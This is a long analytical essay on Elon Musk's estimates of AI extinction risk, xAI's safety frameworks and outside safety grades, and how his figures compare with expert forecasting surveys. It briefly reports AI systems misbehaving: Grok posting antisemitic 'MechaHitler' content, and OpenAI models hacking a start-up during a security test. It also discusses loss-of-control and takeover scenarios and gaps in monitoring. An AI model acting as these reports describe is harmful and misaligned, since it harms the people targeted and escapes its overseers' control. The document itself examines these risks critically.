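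There isn't much sign that xAI's truth-seeking plan works. On July 8, 2025, the day before Musk presented Grok 4, Grok attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to delete the posts (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Nobody died, and a chatbot's vile posts are far less serious than an AI takeover. But the episode shows that xAI couldn't reliably control its own model's behavior on its own platform, and the truth-seeking plan depends mostly on that control.

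Grok may also not be distinctive enough to support the argument. Under cross-examination in the spring of 2026, Musk appeared to admit that xAI had partly "distilled" Grok from OpenAI's models by training it on their output (SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know That AI* (2026)). If the rivals' models have dangerous values, this kind of training could pass some of them on to Grok.

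### The counterweight that sped things up

Musk's second argument, that a dominant company needs a rival, predates xAI. He testified that he helped found OpenAI because he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

In July 2026 he told The Economist how that had turned out. OpenAI was "essentially a counterweight to Google", Anthropic then split off from OpenAI, and Anthropic is now the leader. These steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention", according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). (The transcript assigns this passage to the interviewer, but the speaker is talking about having created OpenAI, so it must be Musk.)

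By Musk's own account, his one earlier attempt to make AI safer by adding a competitor produced two competitors and a faster race. A third competitor may not have the same effect, but since he is repeating a plan that backfired, he should explain what is different this time. He doesn't do so in the published part of the transcript.

Whether a counterweight helps depends on the danger. If we fear that a single company will control superintelligence and use it to rule everyone else, a rival is useful. If we fear that a company will lose control of its superintelligence, each new company is another chance for that to happen. Suppose five companies each have a 4 percent chance of losing control, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is

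1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5 percent,

and a sixth company with the same 4 percent raises it to

1 − 0.96⁶ = 21.7 percent.

The sixth company would have to lower the other five's chances from 4 percent to about 3.2 percent each to cancel out the danger it adds. Real companies use similar methods and would make similar mistakes, so their chances aren't independent and the increase would be smaller. The sixth company might also build a friendly AI that restrains a hostile one. But Musk's own stories, about killer robots and an AI that takes a bad goal literally, are mostly about AI that nobody can control, and it's least clear that a friendly AI would help against that danger.

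SpaceX has also begun selling spare computing capacity to Anthropic, under agreements listed in SpaceX's prospectus. This may be sensible business, but renting computers to the leader does little to hold it back.

### "Join the club"

Musk's newest argument is that nobody can stop AI. He told The Economist that all roads seem to lead to its acceleration, so "you can just sort of be sad about it or join the club".

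This argument is partly right, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would keep developing AI if Musk closed xAI. But xAI could still cause a catastrophe itself, so joining them may make a difference.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with what he had said seconds before. If his decision to create OpenAI accelerated AI, then his decisions affect how AI develops. Perhaps he thinks that one person can speed the technology up but can't slow it down, which is quite plausible. But in that case, starting another AI company would predictably speed it up further, and in March 2023 he signed a letter warning that speeding it up was dangerous.

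In *Elon Musk on AI*, Musk adds that he sometimes thinks that even if there were a button to stop AI, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. This is a better reason to build AI than inevitability, and it is closer to what he told Diamandis in 2024 about the positive scenario outweighing the negative one. But it is only a reason to take the risk, and gives no grounds for thinking that xAI reduces it.

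At the Grok 4 presentation, Musk had given a more personal reason. He predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the chance that it would be bad, since "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also called the pace of progress "in some ways a little terrifying", Hetzner reports.

It would be unfair to treat this remark as Musk's considered case for xAI. People joke about things that frighten them, and he was describing how he had made peace with a risk he thought he couldn't remove. It would be a very poor justification, because it depends on his age. Musk was 54 and wanted to see superintelligence in his lifetime, so he had a reason to want it within a few decades, while a child born that week would lose nothing by waiting until 2080 for a safer version.

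### Twenty percent without xAI, 19 or 21 with it

All of these arguments concern whether AI as a whole is dangerous, or stoppable, or worth it. For xAI to be a safety measure, a narrower claim has to be true:

P(catastrophe | xAI exists) < P(catastrophe | xAI doesn't exist).

Musk's estimate doesn't show whether xAI raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 20 percent without xAI. Lowering it to 19 percent would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation, and raising it to 21 percent would cause as many, but Musk would give his p(doom) as "about 20 percent" in either case.

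Musk doesn't seem to have said how much he thinks xAI changes the risk. His 10 to 20 percent range is too wide to show this, because a single company probably changes the risk by a percentage point or two at most. The range is also for the world as it is, with xAI in it. To defend the company as a response to the danger, he would have to estimate the risk in a world without it, and no interviewer is on record as asking him to.

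An honest estimate of xAI's effect on the risk would add up several smaller effects. Someone who starts at 20 percent might think that xAI's own models add 1.5 points, and that the extra competition adds another point by making the other companies hurry. She might also think that Musk can use his position as a competitor to get all the companies to check one another's work, which subtracts 3.5 points. Her total would then be 19 percent. If she thinks the checking subtracts only 1.5 points, it would be 21 percent. The separate numbers are more useful than the total because a reader can dispute each of them.

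xAI's effect on the risk also depends on what would have happened without it. If its engineers and chips would otherwise have gone to OpenAI and Google, the company speeds the field up by less than its spending suggests, which is a point in Musk's favor. But he could also have used his money and fame differently. The AI segment's capital spending for 2025, $12.7 billion, would pay for a great deal of safety research.

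### What xAI puts in writing

The first of these effects, the risk from xAI's own models, depends on how carefully the company works. The *RMF Draft* (2025), a draft risk management framework dated February 20, was the first of xAI's published plans. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover the Grok that people were already using. xAI planned to release an updated version of the framework within three months.

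The update, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated six months after the draft and covers malicious use, where people use the AI to do harm, and loss of control. To prevent loss of control, xAI relies partly on training its models to be honest and to have values that make them easy to control. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that a developer who believes a model is safe should still prepare for being wrong, for instance with methods that would catch the model attempting something catastrophic. It says Google DeepMind and Anthropic have better plans, and criticizes xAI for not mentioning the use of models inside the company. That's a serious gap, since a dangerous model could do damage before it is released.

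xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 31, 2025) outlines "quantitative thresholds" that the company "may utilize". It also states that AI poses unique difficulties compared with fields that have standard risk management practices, such as aerospace engineering. Such thresholds are rules for deciding when a model is too risky, not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30, 18 days after the listing. In it, xAI commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each major risk using "state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", but it publishes no estimates. It describes loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative" and their probabilities as difficult to predict directly. It says a superintelligence "hypothetically might" escape its developers.

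So Musk has been giving the public a percentage for something whose probability his company considers hard to predict. The company's position is easier to defend, and much closer to the answer he gave David Faber in 2023. But Musk and xAI also differ about the danger itself. xAI treats loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as speculative. Musk more or less expects it. Three weeks after the framework took effect, he told The Economist that he thought it unlikely humans would still be in charge in ten years.

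xAI also promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks are "acceptable", without giving a number for acceptable. Other AI companies are just as vague on this point. The missing number matters more at xAI because of what Musk says in public. If the company were responsible for only a hundredth of a 20 percent risk of extinction, its share would be 0.2 percent, or 16 million expected deaths. No regulator would accept that from a chemical plant.

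### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the pause letter, also grades AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, a panel of academics and governance experts ranked xAI fourth of eight, the highest of the companies with Ds and D-minuses, according to Fortune (2025). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, lowered xAI to an F and ranked it seventh of nine, with 0.65 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with a C+.

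xAI's F for existential safety, the category closest to p(doom), is less damning than it looks. Five other companies also got an F, and nobody did better than a D+. The F for current harms is more telling, because only the French company Mistral shared it. A critic of the index could fairly say that the institute wants AI development to slow down and marks accordingly. Even so, the same graders put xAI below Meta and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

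Before the listing, safety groups wrote to warn SpaceX's investors about xAI. According to a WIRED report carried by Encode, an advocacy group, the letter cites The Washington Post's finding that xAI had just "two or three" people working on safety as of January 2026. Adler, a critic in the report, believes xAI has "historically under-invested" in the problem. The number of safety staff may have risen since, and some engineers presumably do safety work without having it in their job titles. But if the count was even roughly right, xAI had only a few people working on safety while it was spending over a billion dollars a month on equipment.

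### What SpaceX told its shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe what could go wrong, and its lawyers have good reason to be thorough. SpaceX devotes about 30 pages of its prospectus to business risks, including exploding rockets, cascading satellite collisions, earthquakes, and droughts that leave too little water to cool the data centers.

SpaceX also discusses AI risks at length. It warns that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could produce explicit or abusive material, and discloses that authorities are investigating whether people used its AI to make sexualized images of children. It mentions deepfakes, made-up answers and deception by AI, and warns that governments might restrict AI if people perceive it as significantly disruptive to society. It doesn't give a probability of AI catastrophe among these business risks or list AI escaping human control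 as a risk.

The missing percentage means little, because SpaceX doesn't put percentages on earthquakes either. The omission of the catastrophe itself is odder. If the chief executive believes there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity, shareholders are taking about the largest risk any shareholder ever has. An innocent explanation is that risk factors exist to protect a company from lawsuits, and nobody could sue after human extinction. That explanation is weaker for AI that "goes bad", in Musk's Riyadh phrase, without killing everyone, since many shareholders could survive and sue.

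Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX presents the risk of extinction as a reason to invest. It writes that staying on a single planet exposes humanity to existential threats and that it doesn't want us to share the fate of the dinosaurs. Its AI business is part of the plan for escaping such threats.

### Sincere or convenient?

The conflict between Musk's warnings and his business came up repeatedly in the spring of 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. He accused Sam Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the judge that extinction was "a real risk". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, replied, "I believe that you believe that," and added that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology" (Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*). She had already barred an expert witness,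 Russell, from giving his opinion on how likely an extinction event was, according to The Mendocino Voice.

There is a good case that Musk is sincere. He was warning about AI in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. He testified that he could have set up OpenAI to make a profit and "deliberately chose" not to. Others who fear AI also build it, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and gives slightly worse odds. Musk's admission that OpenAI accelerated AI also counts in his favor, because it makes his own role look less heroic.

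In July 2026 he also proposed that leading AI companies, including his own, hold a call every few weeks about safety and give competitors a week or two with each new model before its release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had flagged. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that he wanted this "immediately" and was willing to work with Altman on it. A person who believed that AI was both dangerous and unstoppable might act this way, joining the race and then using his place in it to make everybody more careful.

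OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, implied through hours of questioning that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, through a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). OpenAI also argued that Musk sued to slow it down for xAI's benefit, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. These claims come from a competitor that Musk was suing, so they need independent support.

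A six-month pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would have erased OpenAI's lead without hurting xAI, which had no model. Musk's stories about the danger are also good advertising. The AI in the misgendering story he told Rogan is a caricature of his rivals' products, and he sells the remedy he recommends. His pay now depends on AI too. SpaceX has granted him about 302 million shares, worth tens of billions of dollars at July's prices. He keeps them only if the company reaches certain market values and builds data centers beyond Earth with enormous computing power.

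Even the peer review proposal would benefit Musk, because a company that is behind gains more from an early look at the leader's model than the leader gains in return. xAI also hasn't joined the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats, though they don't share unreleased models.

The charge of self-interest fits almost anything Musk says. OpenAI's side considers his warnings self-interested, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* makes the same complaint about his recent optimism, which "conveniently serves his own interests". If gloom and optimism would both be good for business, neither is evidence of a commercial motive. A more precise charge would be that he is gloomy when he has nothing to sell and cheerful when he does. This fits 2023 and 2026 fairly well, but not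 the years between, when he was raising billions for xAI and volunteering a 20 percent chance of annihilation.

Musk probably believes something like his odds, but it's much harder to believe that xAI is his response to them. People can sincerely fear a technology and build it anyway because it is exciting and profitable, and because they would hate to watch somebody else do it. If xAI's purpose were to reduce the risk, it should be unusually careful, and on the available evidence it is less careful than most of its competitors. Musk could make it more careful without waiting for an agreement, by giving Anthropic and OpenAI two weeks to test the next Grok before he releases it.

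## The Economist interview, Ted Cruz's retelling and the 90 percent figure

In 2026 Musk mostly avoided his 10 to 20 percent range, though other people kept bringing it up. The editor of The Economist raised it with him in July, and Ted Cruz repeated it on daytime television in September. The only number Musk is known to have given that year is 10 percent, in an interview with Chinese state television.

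### The heat death of the universe and a rocket

Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, interviewed Musk for 90 minutes in the lobby of Tesla's factory in Texas. They recorded the conversation on Monday, July 20, and the magazine released it that Thursday, according to Basenor's *The Economist's Musk Interview* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories.

Automatic transcripts of the interview are unreliable about who said what. The transcript of a ten-minute clip, *Elon Musk on AI*, attributes several of Musk's lines to Minton Beddoes. The transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* doesn't label the speakers, but it usually starts a new paragraph when the speaker changes, so most lines are easy to assign.

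Before any percentage came up, Musk said he thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. Minton Beddoes reminded him of an old remark that people would at best become the machines' pet Labradors, and he replied that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures".

She then recalled that on Cruz's podcast "last year" Musk had given a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. She said he had sounded worried then but seemed very relaxed now, and asked whether he had changed his view. Musk answered that he still thought there was a risk and that "it's not zero". His "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side, because he couldn't see any way to stop AI and robots.

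Musk was describing a change of mood, and people can become more cheerful about a danger without thinking it any smaller. The word "still" suggests that his estimate hadn't changed much, but "not zero", a phrase he favored in 2023, could mean 20 percent or one in a million.

Minton Beddoes suggested that Musk had decided AI was inevitable and was going along for the ride. He agreed, saying "Let's enjoy the ride". She tried again, asking whether he thought there was "still" a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would mean the end of humanity, and remarked that this was a high p(doom). Without saying yes or no, Musk replied that in the long run we're all dead, and that according to physics the universe will cool into a "thin gray soup". If so, he said, "it really is all about the journey, because the destination is terrible".

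This doesn't answer a question about the next ten years, as Minton Beddoes pointed out. The last stars should burn for roughly another 100 trillion years, so a catastrophe in the 2030s would deprive humanity of nearly all of the journey. John Maynard Keynes, who coined the line about the long run, was criticizing economists who neglect the present. Musk doesn't seem to believe that only the final destination matters. Two months later he told Chinese television that cities on the Moon or Mars would be a kind of insurance policy for all life.

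Minton Beddoes then asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if he thought it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up and killing him. NASA lost two of its 135 space shuttle missions with their crews, or 1.5 percent, so her hypothetical rocket was roughly seven to 13 times as deadly. Musk replied, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it." He added that all we can do is try to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". The clip's transcript omits "let's say" and attributes the sentence about minimizing the risk to Minton Beddoes, which makes the exchange's only suggestion for lowering the odds appear to be hers.

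His "yes" is weaker than it looks. She had asked whether he would board the rocket, but somebody who can't do anything about the danger is already on it, so Musk had answered an easier question. "Yes, but" can also be a way of acknowledging a question before objecting to it. Even a plain yes wouldn't have confirmed the range, since she had asked what he would do *if* those were the odds. The comparison also flatters him, because the people building AI would be risking everybody's lives, not just their own as a passenger does.

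So Musk neither restated the range nor withdrew it. He readily corrected her on other subjects, so his failure to correct her on this one is modest evidence that he still accepted the range. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, describes him insisting that nobody had died because of cuts to American foreign aid and refusing to believe that the United States has more violent crime than Britain. But he might also have let an old, gloomy estimate pass because he wanted to look on the bright side.

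His answer about control implies a better than even chance that machines will be in control by 2036. Musk doesn't count that as doom, because he thinks the machines will probably care about us. If he gave an 80 percent chance that people lose control and a 20 percent chance of annihilation, which could happen only if they do, he would be giving a one in four chance that machines in control would annihilate us.

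### A question reported as an answer

The Economist left the percentage out of its own article on the interview, as did The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). The latter also refers to Musk's "dismissal of AI safety concerns", an odd description, since he proposed in the same interview that rival companies test one another's models. It says the interview was recorded a day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a start-up during a security test, and released hours before the disclosure. These claims can't both be right, because the interview was recorded on July 20 and released on July 23.

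Other writers took the number from Minton Beddoes' questions and reported it as Musk's new estimate. In a column for Hong Kong's The Standard, the IT specialist Francis Fong wrote that Musk "offered a stark assessment" of a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation. According to Fong, Musk also warned that "logical glitches" could make robots dangerous, though Musk gave no such explanation when Minton Beddoes asked about the odds.

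The Chinese technology site 快科技 published an article titled *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026), which begins "AI has a 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity!" The article's text is more careful than its headline. It accurately reports that the host asked whether the risk was still 10 to 20 percent and that Musk didn't deny the danger.

赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, also reports that Musk didn't deny the risk, but its headline attributes the rocket comparison to him, having him say that he would board a rocket with a 20 percent chance of exploding and enjoy the trip. The article quotes his "yes" and the sentence about minimizing the risk, and cuts the words between them about not being able to do anything. The cut makes him sound as if he were volunteering to take the risk. The two Chinese articles share a sentence word for word, so they probably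 aren't independent accounts.

A Russian agency made the same mistake. АПН's *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026) reports a 10 to 20 percent chance of the end of humanity and says the interviewer was amazed at such a high number in Musk's forecast. She did call the number high, but she had introduced it into the interview herself.

According to the summary above the transcript of *Elon Musk on AI*, Musk "maintained" that the chance was 10 to 20 percent and "still sees" it that way. Every figure, according to the page, links to the moment when somebody said it. The link for this one goes to 1:53 in the clip, where Minton Beddoes is speaking rather than Musk.

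A summary on the forum Free Republic, posted under the clip's title, *Elon Musk on AI*, correctly presents the figure as an earlier estimate, describing a "non-zero" risk that Musk "previously estimated at 10-20%".

### Cruz on *The View*

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation led Evan Hubinger to post his own odds of extinction. Coxon had also told the Wall Street Journal that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

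Cruz was a guest on ABC's talk show *The View* the next day. Alyssa Farah Griffin, one of the hosts, pressed him on what the Senate would do about such warnings, according to Creepy Catalog. Cruz recalled asking Musk for the odds that AI would destroy humanity. He said Musk replied 10 to 20 percent, and he reacted with "Holy crap". He also said he had read Coxon's whole thread on X, and called AI a "catastrophic risk" (AInauten, *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030*). Fortune (2026) lists his phrase "scary as hell" as part of a bipartisan response that earlier warnings hadn't produced.

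TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) carried the story to a wider audience but wrongly dated the podcast to "back in January". Singju Post gives the premiere as March 17, 2025, almost 18 months before *The View*. TMZ's readers would think that Musk gave the number in 2026. The mistake also moves his ten-year deadline from March 2035 to January 2036.

TMZ wrote that Cruz "revealed" the prediction, though it had been public since the podcast came out. Creepy Catalog has the date right but wrongly attributes to Musk Cruz's line about preferring American killer robots to Chinese ones.

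Cruz remembered the number correctly but the rest less precisely. He had originally asked about killer robots, but on *The View* he broadened the outcome to AI destroying humanity by any means. He also may not have said "Holy crap" at the time. In Singju Post's transcript, one of the hosts says it while welcoming Musk, and Cruz responds to the odds with "So soon?"

None of this makes the retelling dishonest, and a senator who takes the risk seriously can do more about it than a podcaster. But viewers heard Musk's number a day after Coxon's warning, which made it seem to support the warning. The number was old, and the version on daytime television no longer mentioned Hinton. The two warnings also differ, because Coxon was reporting that AI developers think extinction *could* happen by 2030, while Musk gave Cruz a probability for a period that might only begin in 2030.

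### Ninety percent good, ten percent "replaced"

Two weeks later, on September 23, Musk gave an interview to the finance channel of China's state broadcaster, CCTV. The channel's first write-up, 央视财经's *专访马斯克，这些热点问题回应了！* (2026), covered robots, education and Chinese high-speed trains but left out the odds, which appear in the full text that 央视财经 (2026) published on September 26.

The reporter had asked what daily life would be like in ten years, with a billion humanoid robots around. In the Chinese text, Musk says he will focus on the optimistic prospect, which has a 90 percent probability. He adds that we can't ignore the 10 percent risk of "being replaced" (被替代), so we have to take AI safety very seriously. He then returns to the optimistic prospect, in which everybody has a robot like C-3PO or R2-D2 from *Star Wars* to look after elderly parents and tutor the children.

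"Being replaced" could mean losing a job, losing control or dying out, but it seems to mean something like machines taking our place altogether. Losing a job hardly fits, because robots do practically all the work even in Musk's *good* scenario, where money stops mattering. Losing control doesn't fit either if he still held the view he gave Minton Beddoes in July, that it was more likely than not.

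But "being replaced" is a translation. Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), a Russian report that links to the broadcaster's international news service, gives the same 90 and 10 percent but calls the bad outcome a negative scenario. Neither version prints Musk's English. A translator may have softened a harsher word, or Musk may have said something as vague as AI that "goes bad", his phrase in Riyadh. The English audio would settle what he said, and until someone quotes it, "being replaced" shouldn't be presented as Musk's own words.

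The 10 percent figure may look like a lower estimate because Musk had sounded relaxed in July and there is no reliable record of him previously giving 10 percent without 20.

Musk was more likely giving the bottom of his old range. He had already called the glass 80 to 90 percent full in Riyadh and with Cruz, so a 90 percent chance of a good future was nothing new. But when he had earlier given a single number, to All-In and to Joe Rogan, it was 20. If he were equally likely to pick 10 or 20, the chance of his picking 20 three times in a row would be only one in eight.

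The passage of time doesn't explain a fall to 10 percent. Suppose the risk was 20 percent over the ten years from March 2025, spread evenly. After 18 months without a catastrophe, the risk for the remaining period would be about 17 percent. A drop to 10 percent would need another reason, and Musk gave none. That summer's news, including OpenAI's models breaking into a start-up and researchers warning of extinction, gave little reason to think the risk had fallen.

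He was also speaking in very round numbers. In the same interview he predicted a billion humanoid robots within ten years, perhaps 10 billion in 15 and 100 billion in 20, and supposed that their number would roughly double every year. Doubling every year would multiply the number by 32 in five years, but his predictions only multiply it by ten. Since he let a discrepancy of about a factor of three pass, he probably didn't mean 10 percent as a careful correction of 20.

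Part of Musk's answer was less casual than in July, because he attached the 10 percent to a call for action, which is a more useful response to the risk than enjoying the ride. Earlier in the interview, he had suggested that China and the United States set up a working group on regulating AI safety, since neither could do it alone.

### Since September

On October 20 the biographer Walter Isaacson released an interview in which Musk again gave no number. Колиниченко (2026), in *Маск*, reported the next day that Musk saw "some probability" of AI becoming a threat to humanity's existence and couldn't do anything to stop it. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩！* (2026), Isaacson had recorded the conversation on August 6, so it was not a retreat from the 10 percent Musk later gave CCTV. It belongs with the July interview, which it closely resembles.

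Musk also told Isaacson how he had estimated the chance that we live in a computer simulation. According to 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he once asked two dinner guests. A leading physicist said zero and a leading computer scientist said 100 percent, so he settled on about 50 percent. He may have been joking, but the method is terrible because it ignores the guests' reasons and depends on who is at dinner. A second physicist who said zero would have lowered the answer to 33 percent.

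People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, released a video interview with Musk about AI and the future of humanity at the end of September. The accompanying text in 中国网's *对话马斯克* (2026) gives no odds of an AI catastrophe.

The most recent statement is from December 1, when Musk spoke to the American magazine Tablet. 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) reports in its headline that he considers the chance of runaway AI destroying humanity "not zero". Ведомости's *Маск* (2026), apparently about the same interview, reports that he listed AI with natural disasters and world war as things that could always bring humanity to the edge of extinction. Neither report includes a percentage, so his latest known number is the 10 percent he gave CCTV.

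## The statements compared with structured forecasts

Musk's range resembles the best-known survey result on the subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean estimate of 14.4 percent from AI researchers, then lists individual estimates, including Musk's at 10 to 30 percent, the range Wikipedia gave at the time. The survey result is a structured forecast, collected with a fixed question, a stated time horizon and a recorded method. Much of its resemblance to Musk's range disappears when we look at the question, so it does not confirm his guess, though a reader could easily think it does.

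### What the AI researchers answered

AI Impacts ran the survey in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part, about 15 percent of those contacted. All had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals the year before. Most got one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

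| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2 percent | 5 percent |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4 percent | 10 percent |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4 percent | 5 percent |

The familiar 14.4 percent therefore comes from fewer than a quarter of the participants.

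The median in the second row is twice the one in the first, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, and so can't be more likely than all of them together. No researcher contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of the questions. But the group's answers are less consistent than Musk's are when he gives killer robots the same odds as AI going bad in general.

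The surveyed researchers were also inconsistent about dates. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are educated guesses and not a reliable guide to the truth.

Musk's estimates would have been on the high side among these researchers, but not unusual. Between 41 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question, put the probability at 10 percent or more. On the 100-year question, the upper and lower quartiles were 19.9 points apart, so at least a quarter of the answers were 19.9 percent or higher.

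### A tournament for extinction forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required much more work from its participants. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, mostly about politics and economics. According to Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's summary of the AI results, they worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

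It's hard to reward a good forecast about 2100, so for the distant dates the organizers also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. The idea is that someone who understands the others' reasoning will predict their answers well, and may also have better answers of their own.

These are the median forecasts for 2100, from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters:

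| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years | 12 percent | 2.13 percent |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3 percent | 0.38 percent |

The experts gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, which is inside Musk's range, and a 3 percent chance of near-total extinction, which is well below it. Musk, by contrast, has given about the same odds for AI that "goes bad" and for annihilation.

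Some of the gap might come from Musk's confidence that superintelligence is close. The organizers tested this kind of explanation in a follow-up survey by asking for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that can fully replace human labor arrives by 2070. The estimate from experts who replied rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, and the superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent. Even on that assumption, the typical expert's estimate was below the bottom of Musk's range.

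The experts were not especially calm about extinction risks, either. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as saying that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously.

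The superforecasters' skill at prediction is a reason to favor their estimates, and participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower risks. But the superforecasters did badly at forecasting AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. In 2022, the belief that powerful AI was a long way off was a reason to give a low risk of extinction, but that reason is now much weaker.

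The tournament didn't settle the disagreement. Few people changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptical group. Musk's upper figure matches the concerned group's estimate and is over 160 times the skeptical group's.

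All of these percentages also call for caution because the way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. In a separate survey of college graduates, the institute found that the estimated risk of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million when it changed the question format and gave examples of very unlikely events. People are used to percentages between 1 and 99, and "one in a million" may not occur to them without such an example. One of the institute's employees, commenting under the announcement, suspected that experts and superforecasters were less susceptible than the public. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. Interviewers have always discussed Musk's odds with him in percentages, so we don't know what he would say if asked to give them as "one in" some number.

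### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. In the round of May and June 2026, it asked about AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same scale of disaster as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two different futures:

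| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

Musk expects rapid progress, so the second row is the right comparison. His relevant estimate is the 10 or 20 percent chance of killer robots within five to ten years that he gave Ted Cruz. If we spread the experts' risk evenly between 2030 and 2050, they give about a 2 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by early 2035. Musk's estimate is at least five times higher and is for a far worse outcome.

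The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Such an event would count as AI going bad. By the panel's standards, Musk's 10 to 20 percent in Riyadh was much too low if he meant something that mild, and much too high if he meant annihilation.

A 2026 study of expert opinion produced one estimate within Musk's range and another just above it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reports on 272 experts who answered questions in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments carried on as they were, and about 12 percent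 if they took sensible, affordable precautions.

That estimate resembles Musk's range but has a deadline, and its definition of "catastrophe" included over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A very bad cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournament's participants gave only 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030, partly because their definition required about 800 million deaths. They also caution that their own percentages summarize what experts believe and are not frequencies checked against real events.

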